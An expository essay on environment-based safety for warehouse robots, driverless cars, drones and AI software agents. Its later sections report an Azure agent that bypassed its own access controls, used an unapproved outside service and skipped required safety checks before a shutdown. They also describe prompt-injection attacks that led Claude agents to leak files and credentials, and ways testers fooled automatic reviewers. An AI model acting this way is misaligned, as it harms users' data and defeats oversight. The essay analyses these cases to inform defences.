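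Amazon's robotic warehouses extend the robot cell to a whole floor. In many of them, flat robots slide under the shelves and carry them across a fenced floor to workers at its edge, who would walk along the shelves to collect goods in a traditional warehouse. Each robot finds its position from markers on the floor, so it can navigate without having to interpret its surroundings. Workers who have to enter the fenced area, for example to pick up a fallen item, wear a vest with a transmitter. The robots detect its signal, slow down and keep away.

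The vest inexpensively makes people observable, but only if they wear it. The layout and markers also depend on someone keeping the floor clear and the codes readable. These problems are manageable inside the fence because one company controls the building and can train everyone who enters.

The injury record is less reassuring. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study comparing Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers with its traditional ones. The robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The increase was largest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

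Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traditional center has 2 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. The same percentages would give a robotic center 1.2 severe and about 7.1 non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 6 to 8.3. The total would fall only if severe injuries were initially almost twice as common as non-severe ones. Whether a center with fewer broken bones and more strained shoulders is safer depends on how much weight each kind of injury gets, and a worker with a permanent shoulder problem might not consider that injury "non-severe".

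A likely reason for the pattern is that the robots removed some dangerous work while the remaining work became faster. Carrier Management (2020) summarizes an investigation in which the news organization Reveal found that Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to handle about 100 items an hour, and workers in robotic ones up to 400, or one every 9 seconds. The seasonal peaks also fit this explanation, because orders increase between October and December while the fence and the robots stay the same. Amazon also hires many temporary workers for the peaks, but it does so at both kinds of center.

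Other figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites. OnLabor gives the coalition's 2019 figure for these sites as 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% more than at the sites without robots. Amazon argues that its critics rely on a rate that OSHA does not define as a measure of serious injuries. That rate includes workers who stayed on the job with lighter duties, whereas Amazon prefers to count only injuries that require time off. Both findings could be true if the researchers' "severe" injuries are mostly ones that require time off. Robots would then have reduced those injuries while increasing the ones that led to lighter duties.

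The designers of the floor wanted to prevent collisions, and the fence did so by keeping robots and workers apart. But harm increased at the workstation, outside the fence, where the surroundings had also changed. Environment shaping can likewise miss harms that its designers were not trying to prevent. A safety review of such a warehouse would have to include the pace of work as well as the distance between people and machines.

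### Mine trucks and their controlled zones

Open-pit mines apply the same separation across many square kilometers. Rio Tinto began running driverless haul trucks in Western Australia in 2008, and other mining companies later did the same. Each mine sets aside a controlled zone with barriers and gates. A control system holds a surveyed map of the roads, gives each truck a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it. Every grader, bulldozer and pickup that enters the zone carries a transmitter that reports its position. People on foot stay out unless the controllers first close part of the zone to the trucks. If a truck loses its data link or its sensors detect an obstacle, it stops.

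The transmitters work much like the warehouse vests and fail in the same way. Only the truck's own sensors can detect a pickup without a transmitter, or a rock on the road. The map is harder to maintain than a warehouse's because digging moves the roads and the edges of the pit. Rain also changes how long a loaded truck takes to stop. Stopping is usually safe here because everyone in the zone expects driverless trucks and the road has no ordinary traffic.

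A mine with driverless trucks may have fewer injuries even if the trucks drive no better than people did, because a rollover can't hurt a driver who isn't in the cab. Anyone who judged the driving system by comparing injuries before and after automation would credit it with this benefit, which comes from moving the driver out of the truck.

### Driving only where the conditions are right

A city can't fence off its streets for driverless cars, so the operator limits where and when the cars drive. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), may exclude freeways, heavy snow or a neighborhood that the company has not yet mapped. The service refuses requests for rides outside the area. The ODD restricts only the operator's cars, so it doesn't control what other road users do around them.

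Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, is the largest US operator of driverless cars. Before opening service in an area, the company makes a detailed map of its lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. Each car compares the map with its sensor readings to help it locate itself and notice changes. This preparation consists mostly of gathering information and leaves the streets unchanged. Roadwork can make the map inaccurate within an afternoon.

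When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, such as whether a lane is closed, it can request help from a person at a remote center. The person answers or suggests a path, and the car keeps driving itself. If it cannot continue, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over but sometimes by stopping in its lane. Like the conservative agent with its mentor, the car depends on a prompt answer and a safe place to stop, which could be a quiet side street but not the exit of a fire station.

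### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

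| City | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
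2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver had one per 100.
3. For injury crashes, it adds an estimate of those that people never report to the police, which is 32% of the total nationally.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighborhoods.

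The third step raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be smaller, at about 74%. Between the cities in the table, Waymo's rate varies by less than a factor of two and the human rate by more than a factor of three, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the human rate.

The most common criticism is that the benchmark includes all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo answers that it wants to measure how its cars change the present situation, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk or sober. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one. Still, Waymo's cars would lose their advantage only if careful drivers were in injury crashes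 less than a fifth as often as the average driver on the same streets, which would be a very low rate even for careful drivers.

The benchmark doesn't remove every difference. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. And 271 million miles are few for measuring deaths. US drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each death, so at that rate one would expect only three or four deaths over that distance.

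The comparison also covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide without hitting it, federal rules may require a report, but Waymo excludes the crash because police data would not count an untouched car either. This makes the two rates comparable, but it leaves out harm that the cars cause to traffic around them without contact, such as when a stopped car delays an ambulance.

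### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's.

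The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They started from 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' vehicles with the automation engaged, some with a human supervisor on board, and kept 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%.

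The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo later reported 90% fewer crashes with injuries. They count different kinds of crash over different years, and Waymo weights its benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but over few miles. Both analyses conclude that the cars crash less often overall, but the percentage for any single city is much less dependable.

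Robbins argued that a car whose envelope is too hard to build should not be on the road. The driverless cars in these cities have only a partial envelope, since nobody can list everything they will encounter, yet they injure people far less often than human drivers do. That is good evidence against his verdict on cars, at least if we compare them with the drivers they replace. However, people gathered this evidence by putting the cars on the road and counting injuries, which is the approach he objected to.

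### What companies must report after a crash

The crash data come from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The version in force since June 2025 names the companies that must report and applies if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company therefore can't avoid a report by handing control to a person at the last moment. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), automated vehicles have two deadlines:

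- Within five days of learning of it, a company must report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- By the 15th of the following month, it must report other crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit something rather than being hit.

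NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from 67 makers and operators of automated vehicles. It names the company in each report it publishes, so each crash can be traced to a responsible organization, which is harder to do for incidents in many workplaces.

The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the institute considers the current system too weak to monitor a large expansion. NHTSA replies that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency also declined to collect reports of near-misses because of the burden on companies. As a result, there is no report when a car brakes in time for something missing from its map, although counting such events would show how often the assumptions about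 the car's surroundings fail.

Each report does include whether the vehicle was inside its ODD when it crashed. This would be one of the most useful facts for judging prepared environments, because a crash inside the ODD suggests a problem with the car or with how its makers defined the conditions, while a crash outside it suggests that the limits failed to keep the car within those conditions. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to keep that answer confidential, along with the description of the crash.

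Crash records are less complete for privately owned cars with partial automation, in which a person must keep watching the road. The manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner calls. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor because it learns of more. Consumer Reports criticized the 2025 version of the reporting rules for no longer requiring a report on these cars when the only sign of a serious crash is that a vehicle was towed.

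### Drones with license plates

Drones can fly over fences, so US regulators have relied heavily on making them identifiable. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Remote Identification of Drones* explains that any drone its owner must register has to broadcast its identity and position while flying. The rule also applies to drones that fly themselves, though most drones have a human pilot and are not autonomous agents in the sense used here. A drone with built-in Remote ID also broadcasts the position of its control station. An add-on module broadcasts the takeoff point instead, which is less helpful for finding a pilot who has walked away. Drones without Remote ID may fly in certain approved areas.

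Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA and authorized officials can match it to an owner. For ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, researchers placed receivers near several airports and cities. During a flight restriction for a VIP visit to Indianapolis in July 2024, they detected two drones in the restricted area. They suspected that one belonged to the police, but could not confirm it. The other had a poor view of the protected site, so it was less likely to be doing security work. The researchers could detect both drones from their broadcasts, but could not tell whether either flight was authorized.

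Remote ID coverage is also incomplete. In April 2025, about 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones included Remote ID. Receivers had a range of about 10 miles or less, and no national network connected them. Most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, so police who learned of a violation had little time to find the pilot. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that police agencies knew little about the system. The FAA has since built an interface for looking up owners and shown it to police, but as of May 2026 the government still could not provide networked, real-time positions.

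The FAA's maps for automatic drone flight approval also have gaps. ASSURE found that they did not seem to account for heliports. At one hospital in Daytona Beach, a drone pilot could get approval to fly over the rooftop landing pad at up to 100 feet above the ground. A pilot who followed the map could therefore still fly into a helicopter's path, and Remote ID would identify the pilot only afterward.

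### Taking away the lock

For years, drones from DJI, the dominant manufacturer, also had geofencing. Their software contained a map of restricted zones, such as airports and prisons, and prevented the drones from flying in them unless DJI unlocked them. On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing these no-fly zones in the United States with warning zones based on FAA data (DJI, 2025). The app now alerts pilots, but they can still fly into the zones.

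DJI gives several reasons for removing the geofencing lock. Regulators hold the operator responsible and have never required geofencing. Pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to review their request by hand, which could delay rescue services. The old zones also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's map. These practical problems are real, much like the unfinished tasks in the tests of protective software, but they justify repairing the lock more than removing it. Better map data would have fixed the mismatch, and DJI could in principle have unlocked a drone automatically whenever the FAA approved a flight. DJI's case therefore depends mostly on its argument that the operator is responsible.

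Remote ID cannot replace the lock, because it works after the drone has taken off. It may deter a pilot who knows the rules and fears a fine, which can reach $75,000 per violation according to the FAA. It does not stop a pilot who ignores a warning by mistake, or a machine that fines do not deter. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that drones under 250 grams also lost their geofencing, and that their pilots can switch Remote ID off. Days before the change, one of these small drones had damaged a firefighting plane near Los Angeles, so the old system had not been reliable either.

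These sources contain no measurements of the change's effects. DJI says that similar changes in Europe brought no evidence of increased risk. ASSURE's researchers predicted more flights into protected areas, but they had finished collecting data before the change. Some drones were already exceeding the existing limits. About 22% of the drone activity the researchers recorded was above 400 feet, the usual legal maximum, although pilots may fly higher near tall structures.

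### The machine, the place and the preparation

A good record may reflect a capable agent, good preparation or an environment that was easy to begin with. When Waymo improves its software, it may also update its maps, add remote staff and open new streets, and the crash rate reflects all of these changes together.

Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same neighborhoods removes part of the problem. San Francisco is not an easy city by its human crash rate, and Waymo's cars do well there. But the adjustment measures how hard a place is for people, and other things may be hard for a machine. Suppose a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry streets and 4 in snow, while human drivers have 3 and 5. If the company operates only on dry streets, the car's crash rate will be 83% lower than the human rate. In snow it would be only 20% lower, so the 83% figure, though accurate,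 would overstate the benefit to a city with long winters.

The warehouse comparison has a similar weakness. Amazon decided which centers would get robots, and those centers may differ from the others in age, staff or the goods they handle. Even if they did not, the comparison would not separate the effects of the fence, the robots and the faster pace.

Separating the causes requires changing one at a time, as Pyo and colleagues did with their simulated appliances. Amazon could keep the robots but lower the hourly target at some randomly chosen robotic centers, and see whether minor injuries fall. A driverless-car company could run the same software version in two similar districts and provide extra road sensors or better-marked pickup spots in only one. It could also publish its crashes and miles for each software version, separately for driving inside and outside the ODD. Switching off the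 maps for a random half of the cars would test the maps' value most directly, but on public roads it would expose people to the risk that the maps may prevent, so that test should be run in simulation or on a closed track.

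## Software agents in production: restricted access, logs and identity

A company that runs a software agent controls much more of its surroundings than the operator of a driverless car does. The company decides which files the agent can open, which networks it can reach and which accounts it can use, and it can record every command. Companies sometimes learn which of these limits they need only through failures. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services, is a well-documented example. It is a language model with tools, a place to run code and access to systems that customers rely on. It can investigate why a website is slow, for example, and then restart a server or add capacity. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four early failures and how their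 team rebuilt the agent's surroundings in response.

### Four failures without an attacker

In an early test, the agent's temporary login for GitHub, a site where developers store code, expired. The agent read its own source code, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new credentials in its own files. The agent had rebuilt for itself the part of the surrounding software that should have controlled its access.

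Another time, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found online. This was only a test image, but a customer's data could have reached an unknown company in the same way.

The agent also found a credential left in a customer's code. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, with a reminder never to use it. No routine for replacing old credentials covered either of these new copies.

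The remaining failure involved a virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares physical hardware with others. The agent's instructions required five safety checks before shutting down such a machine. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent's memory contained a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, so it skipped the last two checks and shut the machine down.

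A conservative agent would have stopped when the logs disappeared, which would probably have been safe because the machine would have kept running. But nothing outside the agent enforced the rule about the five checks, so the rule depended on the agent following it. Microsoft concludes that an agent will eventually take any action its surroundings permit. This is a sensible assumption for a designer because it covers both mistakes and attacks, although it is too strong as a prediction. For example, someone who can write to a log that the agent reads could plant an instruction there and cause the same result on purpose.

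### Four layers outside the agent's reach

At first, the agent's control software ran on the same computer as the model's code, so the agent could read the login procedure. Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a separate small virtual machine for each agent and left the control software outside. The agent can still install programs and change files inside its machine, but it cannot access the control software, and the network blocks every destination Microsoft has not allowed. The agent could still try to upload a screenshot to an unknown service, but the upload would fail.

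The tools inside the virtual machine still have to log in to GitHub and other services. If they held real passwords, any faulty or malicious code running beside them would have those passwords too. Microsoft therefore gives each tool a placeholder. All outgoing requests pass through a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine, which checks the placeholder and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. A placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a placeholder issued for sending a change to one code repository doesn't work for any other repository on the same site.

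Neither measure would have saved the virtual machine, because the agent had valid access and used it wrongly. To deal with such cases, Microsoft wants approval to depend on three things:

- the operation, since a restart is usually less disruptive than a shutdown;
- the target, which may be a disposable test machine or one that many services depend on;
- the evidence, which may be current and confirmed, or partly missing.

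A guard separate from the agent's own reasoning scores each proposed action on all three. Low-risk actions go ahead, and the others wait for a person. The same shutdown command could therefore go ahead after five completed checks but have to wait for a person after only three.

The last layer restricts the agent according to who gives it a task. When a team shares one agent, an employee might get it to do something the employee has no right to do, or teach it a habit that it later applies while working for an administrator. Security engineers call a program whose powers are misused in this way a confused deputy. Microsoft's answer is to let the requester's role determine, before the model starts to reason, which tools, memory, resources and credentials the agent can use. The agent can never exceed the requester's authority, and its surroundings may restrict the agent further.

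### What was running and what was not

By August 2026, these layers had reached different stages.

| Layer | Described as in use | In trial or unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated execution | A virtual machine per agent, network closed by default | |
| Credentials | Placeholders that the proxy exchanges | A filter that removes secrets from tool output, in an internal pilot |
| Approval | Reading is free, changes need a person's approval, deletion is blocked | The guard that scores operation, target and evidence |
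| Requester's authority | Roles that determine tools, memory and credentials | |

The pilot filter would have kept the customer's credential out of the agent's memory. The guard addresses the shutdown most directly, but Microsoft calls it the least settled part. Until it is ready, people have to approve every change. That helps only if every change reaches them, and the agent had shut down the virtual machine by a route the approval rules did not cover.

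Microsoft admits that it keeps finding gaps of this kind. In one that it recently closed, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different channel. In another, an outside tool server could add to what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol connecting it to the agent could not detect the change. An agent's surroundings therefore need to be checked more than once when someone else can change them later.

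Microsoft's customer documentation describes a somewhat different product, with an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes immediately, limited only by the permissions of its own account. The engineers may be describing a newer version or a stricter setup. In the documentation's example, the agent proposes to restart a service, partly because a restart solved a similar problem before. The agent also relied on something it remembered when it shut down the virtual machine. In the example, though, it has fresh readings that show the service running out of memory, and a mistaken restart does less damage than a mistaken shutdown. But in autonomous mode, nobody would check whether those readings existed.

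The engineers do not report how many tasks the agent completed, how many harmful actions it attempted, or how either number changed after the redesign. Some of their claims don't depend on such data. For example, if the network blocks all unlisted destinations, an upload to an unlisted service fails. But we can't tell how often the agent still causes harm through permitted actions, or how much work the restrictions prevent.

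### When people approve almost everything

More figures are available for coding agents, which write and run code, often on a developer's own computer. Two of the most widely used are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

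Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

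The testers weren't risking their own projects, so developers at work might be more careful, but that doesn't explain why the testers got worse as the number of requests increased. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so people seem to review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. This is encouraging for Microsoft's agent if it asks only about changes and shows its evidence, but less so if one incident produces dozens of requests.

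Many developers avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Strict checks may protect users less than looser ones if users turn the strict ones off.

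### A boundary first, then a reviewer

Sandboxes reduce the number of permission requests without requiring more trust in the agent. The agent can work freely on certain files and contact certain servers, and needs permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer requests in internal use and explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system's settings to give itself network access.

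OpenAI adds a second model, Auto-review, which approves or refuses requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after 3. Auto-review therefore reduced interruptions to the user from a potential 720 to 3.

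The sandbox handled 93% of the actions without involving the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users, therefore recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many routine actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, a developer can give the agent a folder for temporary files, so that writing files there doesn't need review.

Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is acceptable. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so these cannot mislead it. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Edits inside the project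 folder skip the classifier, because the developer can review and reverse them later.

The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's measurements, the first stage, a quick filter, on its own missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsidered everything the filter had blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

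In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid testers | One planted command each | 13.6% |
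| Claude Code's classifier | The same commands | 89% |
| Claude Code's classifier, earlier test | 52 real cases of overreach | 83% |
| Claude Code's classifier, earlier test | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial cases of overreach | 90.3% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 99.3% |

Each company tested its own product on different actions, so the results in the table don't show which product is better. They do suggest that an automatic reviewer catches far more than a person who has been approving requests for an hour. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for riskier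 work.

Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, these reviewers provide no guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. People also see less of what agents do as automatic reviewers take over. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

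### Leaks through permitted routes

A sandbox can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Outside security researchers placed a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions, read other files and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

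Anthropic concludes that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. Its repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential. Microsoft's placeholders apply the same idea more broadly, since each is tied to one operation as well as one destination. However, Anthropic also found that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the parts it had built itself, including this proxy, failed. Microsoft's credential layer also depends on a proxy the company built itself, so outside testers should examine that proxy most closely.

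In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Checking whether the user had asked for the action would not have helped, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

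Developers may also overestimate what their sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but the agent's file tools and connected tool servers still run directly on the computer. To restrict those too, a developer has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. The virtual machine that isolated Claude Cowork from the rest of a company's computer prevented the company's security software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve the agent's event logs afterward, but that is slower than live monitoring. Developers who isolate an agent therefore need to build a way to monitor it at the same time.

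### What developers check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users in August and September 2026 about how they supervise coding agents at work. Of these, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. For individual kinds of action, this share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

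Among people who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterward does not make up for approving actions this way, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Respondents who knew about the dangers did not review requests more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and get more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could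 injure someone also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey had no question about which requests the respondents' settings approved automatically. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be reasonable. Anthropic's experiment avoids that last problem because the planted command was clearly dangerous.

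For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understand an agent mainly through what they can see and review, while much of its background activity stays unclear to them. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Rules written in advance are not a simple solution. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants had written themselves blocked less overreach than decisions about each action.

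When Wu and colleagues asked people what would make them give agents more freedom, 66% of respondents wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted at least one of three things: limits on what the agent can access, a view of what it is doing, or a way to undo mistakes. Most of these are changes to the agent's surroundings. The ability to undo mistakes deserves more attention than it gets, because it still helps after both the sandbox and the reviewer have failed.

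### An envelope drawn by an organization

How much freedom an agent gets depends more on who is using it than on the kind of work. Among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, individual differences explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The researchers therefore recommend that teams agree on permissions.

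*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Danish Business Authority, a government agency that handles company registrations and financial statements, uses machine-learning models whose results nobody can fully explain. The agency set clear boundaries for where each model operates, selected its training data carefully, and controlled what went into the model and what happened to its output. These controls allowed the agency to use models that performed better but were harder to explain. They largely cover the things Robbins wants people to know about a machine before they use it. This case study of a single organization shows how staff and software can maintain an envelope together, but it doesn't measure how many errors the envelope prevents.

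The agency could do this because each model had a narrow task. Azure SRE Agent is more general and can run almost any Azure command. An organization can set such an agent's permissions in advance, but it has to judge many of the agent's actions as they come up, and afterward it needs to know who was responsible for them.

### Tying an agent's actions to a person

Within one company, keeping such a record mostly requires good logging. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's own logs can add the user's request, the approval decisions, each tool's results and the connections that the network rules allowed or refused. When security software raises an alarm, another AI system reads these logs and helps OpenAI's staff tell an attack from a harmless mistake.

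Even a complete log may give an investigator no obvious sign that anything went wrong. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

Between companies, the problem is harder because the two sides share no log. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents, which they compare to traffic lights and speed cameras as opposed to driver training. Three of their proposals would make agents accountable:

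- An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with other useful information attached.
- Identity binding connects that copy, or its actions, to a legally responsible person or company.
- Certification lets someone vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data.

Suppose an online shop receives 500 fraudulent orders in an hour. With today's logins, they might look like orders from 500 unrelated customers. If each order carried an agent ID, the shop might find that 480 came from one agent and the helper agents it had started. The shop could block those agents without turning away other customers' agents, and ask whoever held the identity records to find the person responsible. Another proposal is to give agents a separate channel, which the shop could close during an attack while it kept serving people.

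Most of these measures work only if many organizations take part. A shop gains nothing from an identifier it cannot check, and a fraudster will not volunteer one. Chan and colleagues note that systems for stopping an agent or reversing its actions are useful even to a single company, so companies with little money might start there. Certification can also mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often failed to check them, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

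Another open question is whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, with the user's permissions. Anthropic suspects that the answer will be a mixture. Microsoft's rule that the agent may do no more than its requester is clear when somebody makes a request. But when an alarm starts the agent at night, there is no requester, and the agent acts on authority that an administrator delegated earlier. The log then needs to name that administrator, or it will record only that the agent acted on its own account.

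### What the companies disclose

Customers can ask for such records only if they know what a product keeps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 items of public information sought for each. Across all the agents, no information was found for 135 of the 240 safety items. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An evaluation of the model alone would have missed Microsoft's failures, which depended on the files, networks and credentials around the model.

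Most of the agents did not tell users or outsiders by default that they were AI. A website that one of them visits may therefore be unable to apply special rules to it, let alone find its owner. For many agents sold to businesses, it is unclear from public documents whether anyone can monitor an individual run, according to the index as quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

An agent may have safeguards that its company has not documented. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and some companies may share details only with paying customers. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The index is nearly a year old, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since published the accounts of their controls described here. Those accounts are detailed, but each company chose what to include.

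### Who holds the records

Logs that tie every action to a person can expose private information about that person. Codex's logs can include the full text of what employees type, which is useful after a break-in but could let a manager read an employee's questions about an illness or a complaint. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. If records of an agent's activity leaked, attackers could also learn which users are worth targeting and which websites to plant instructions on.

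One proposal is for a trusted intermediary to hold the identities of the people responsible for agents and reveal them only under certain conditions, such as legal action. The other party might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Remote ID for drones works in a similar way, and both systems are of little use if the people entitled to look someone up do not know how or cannot do it in time.

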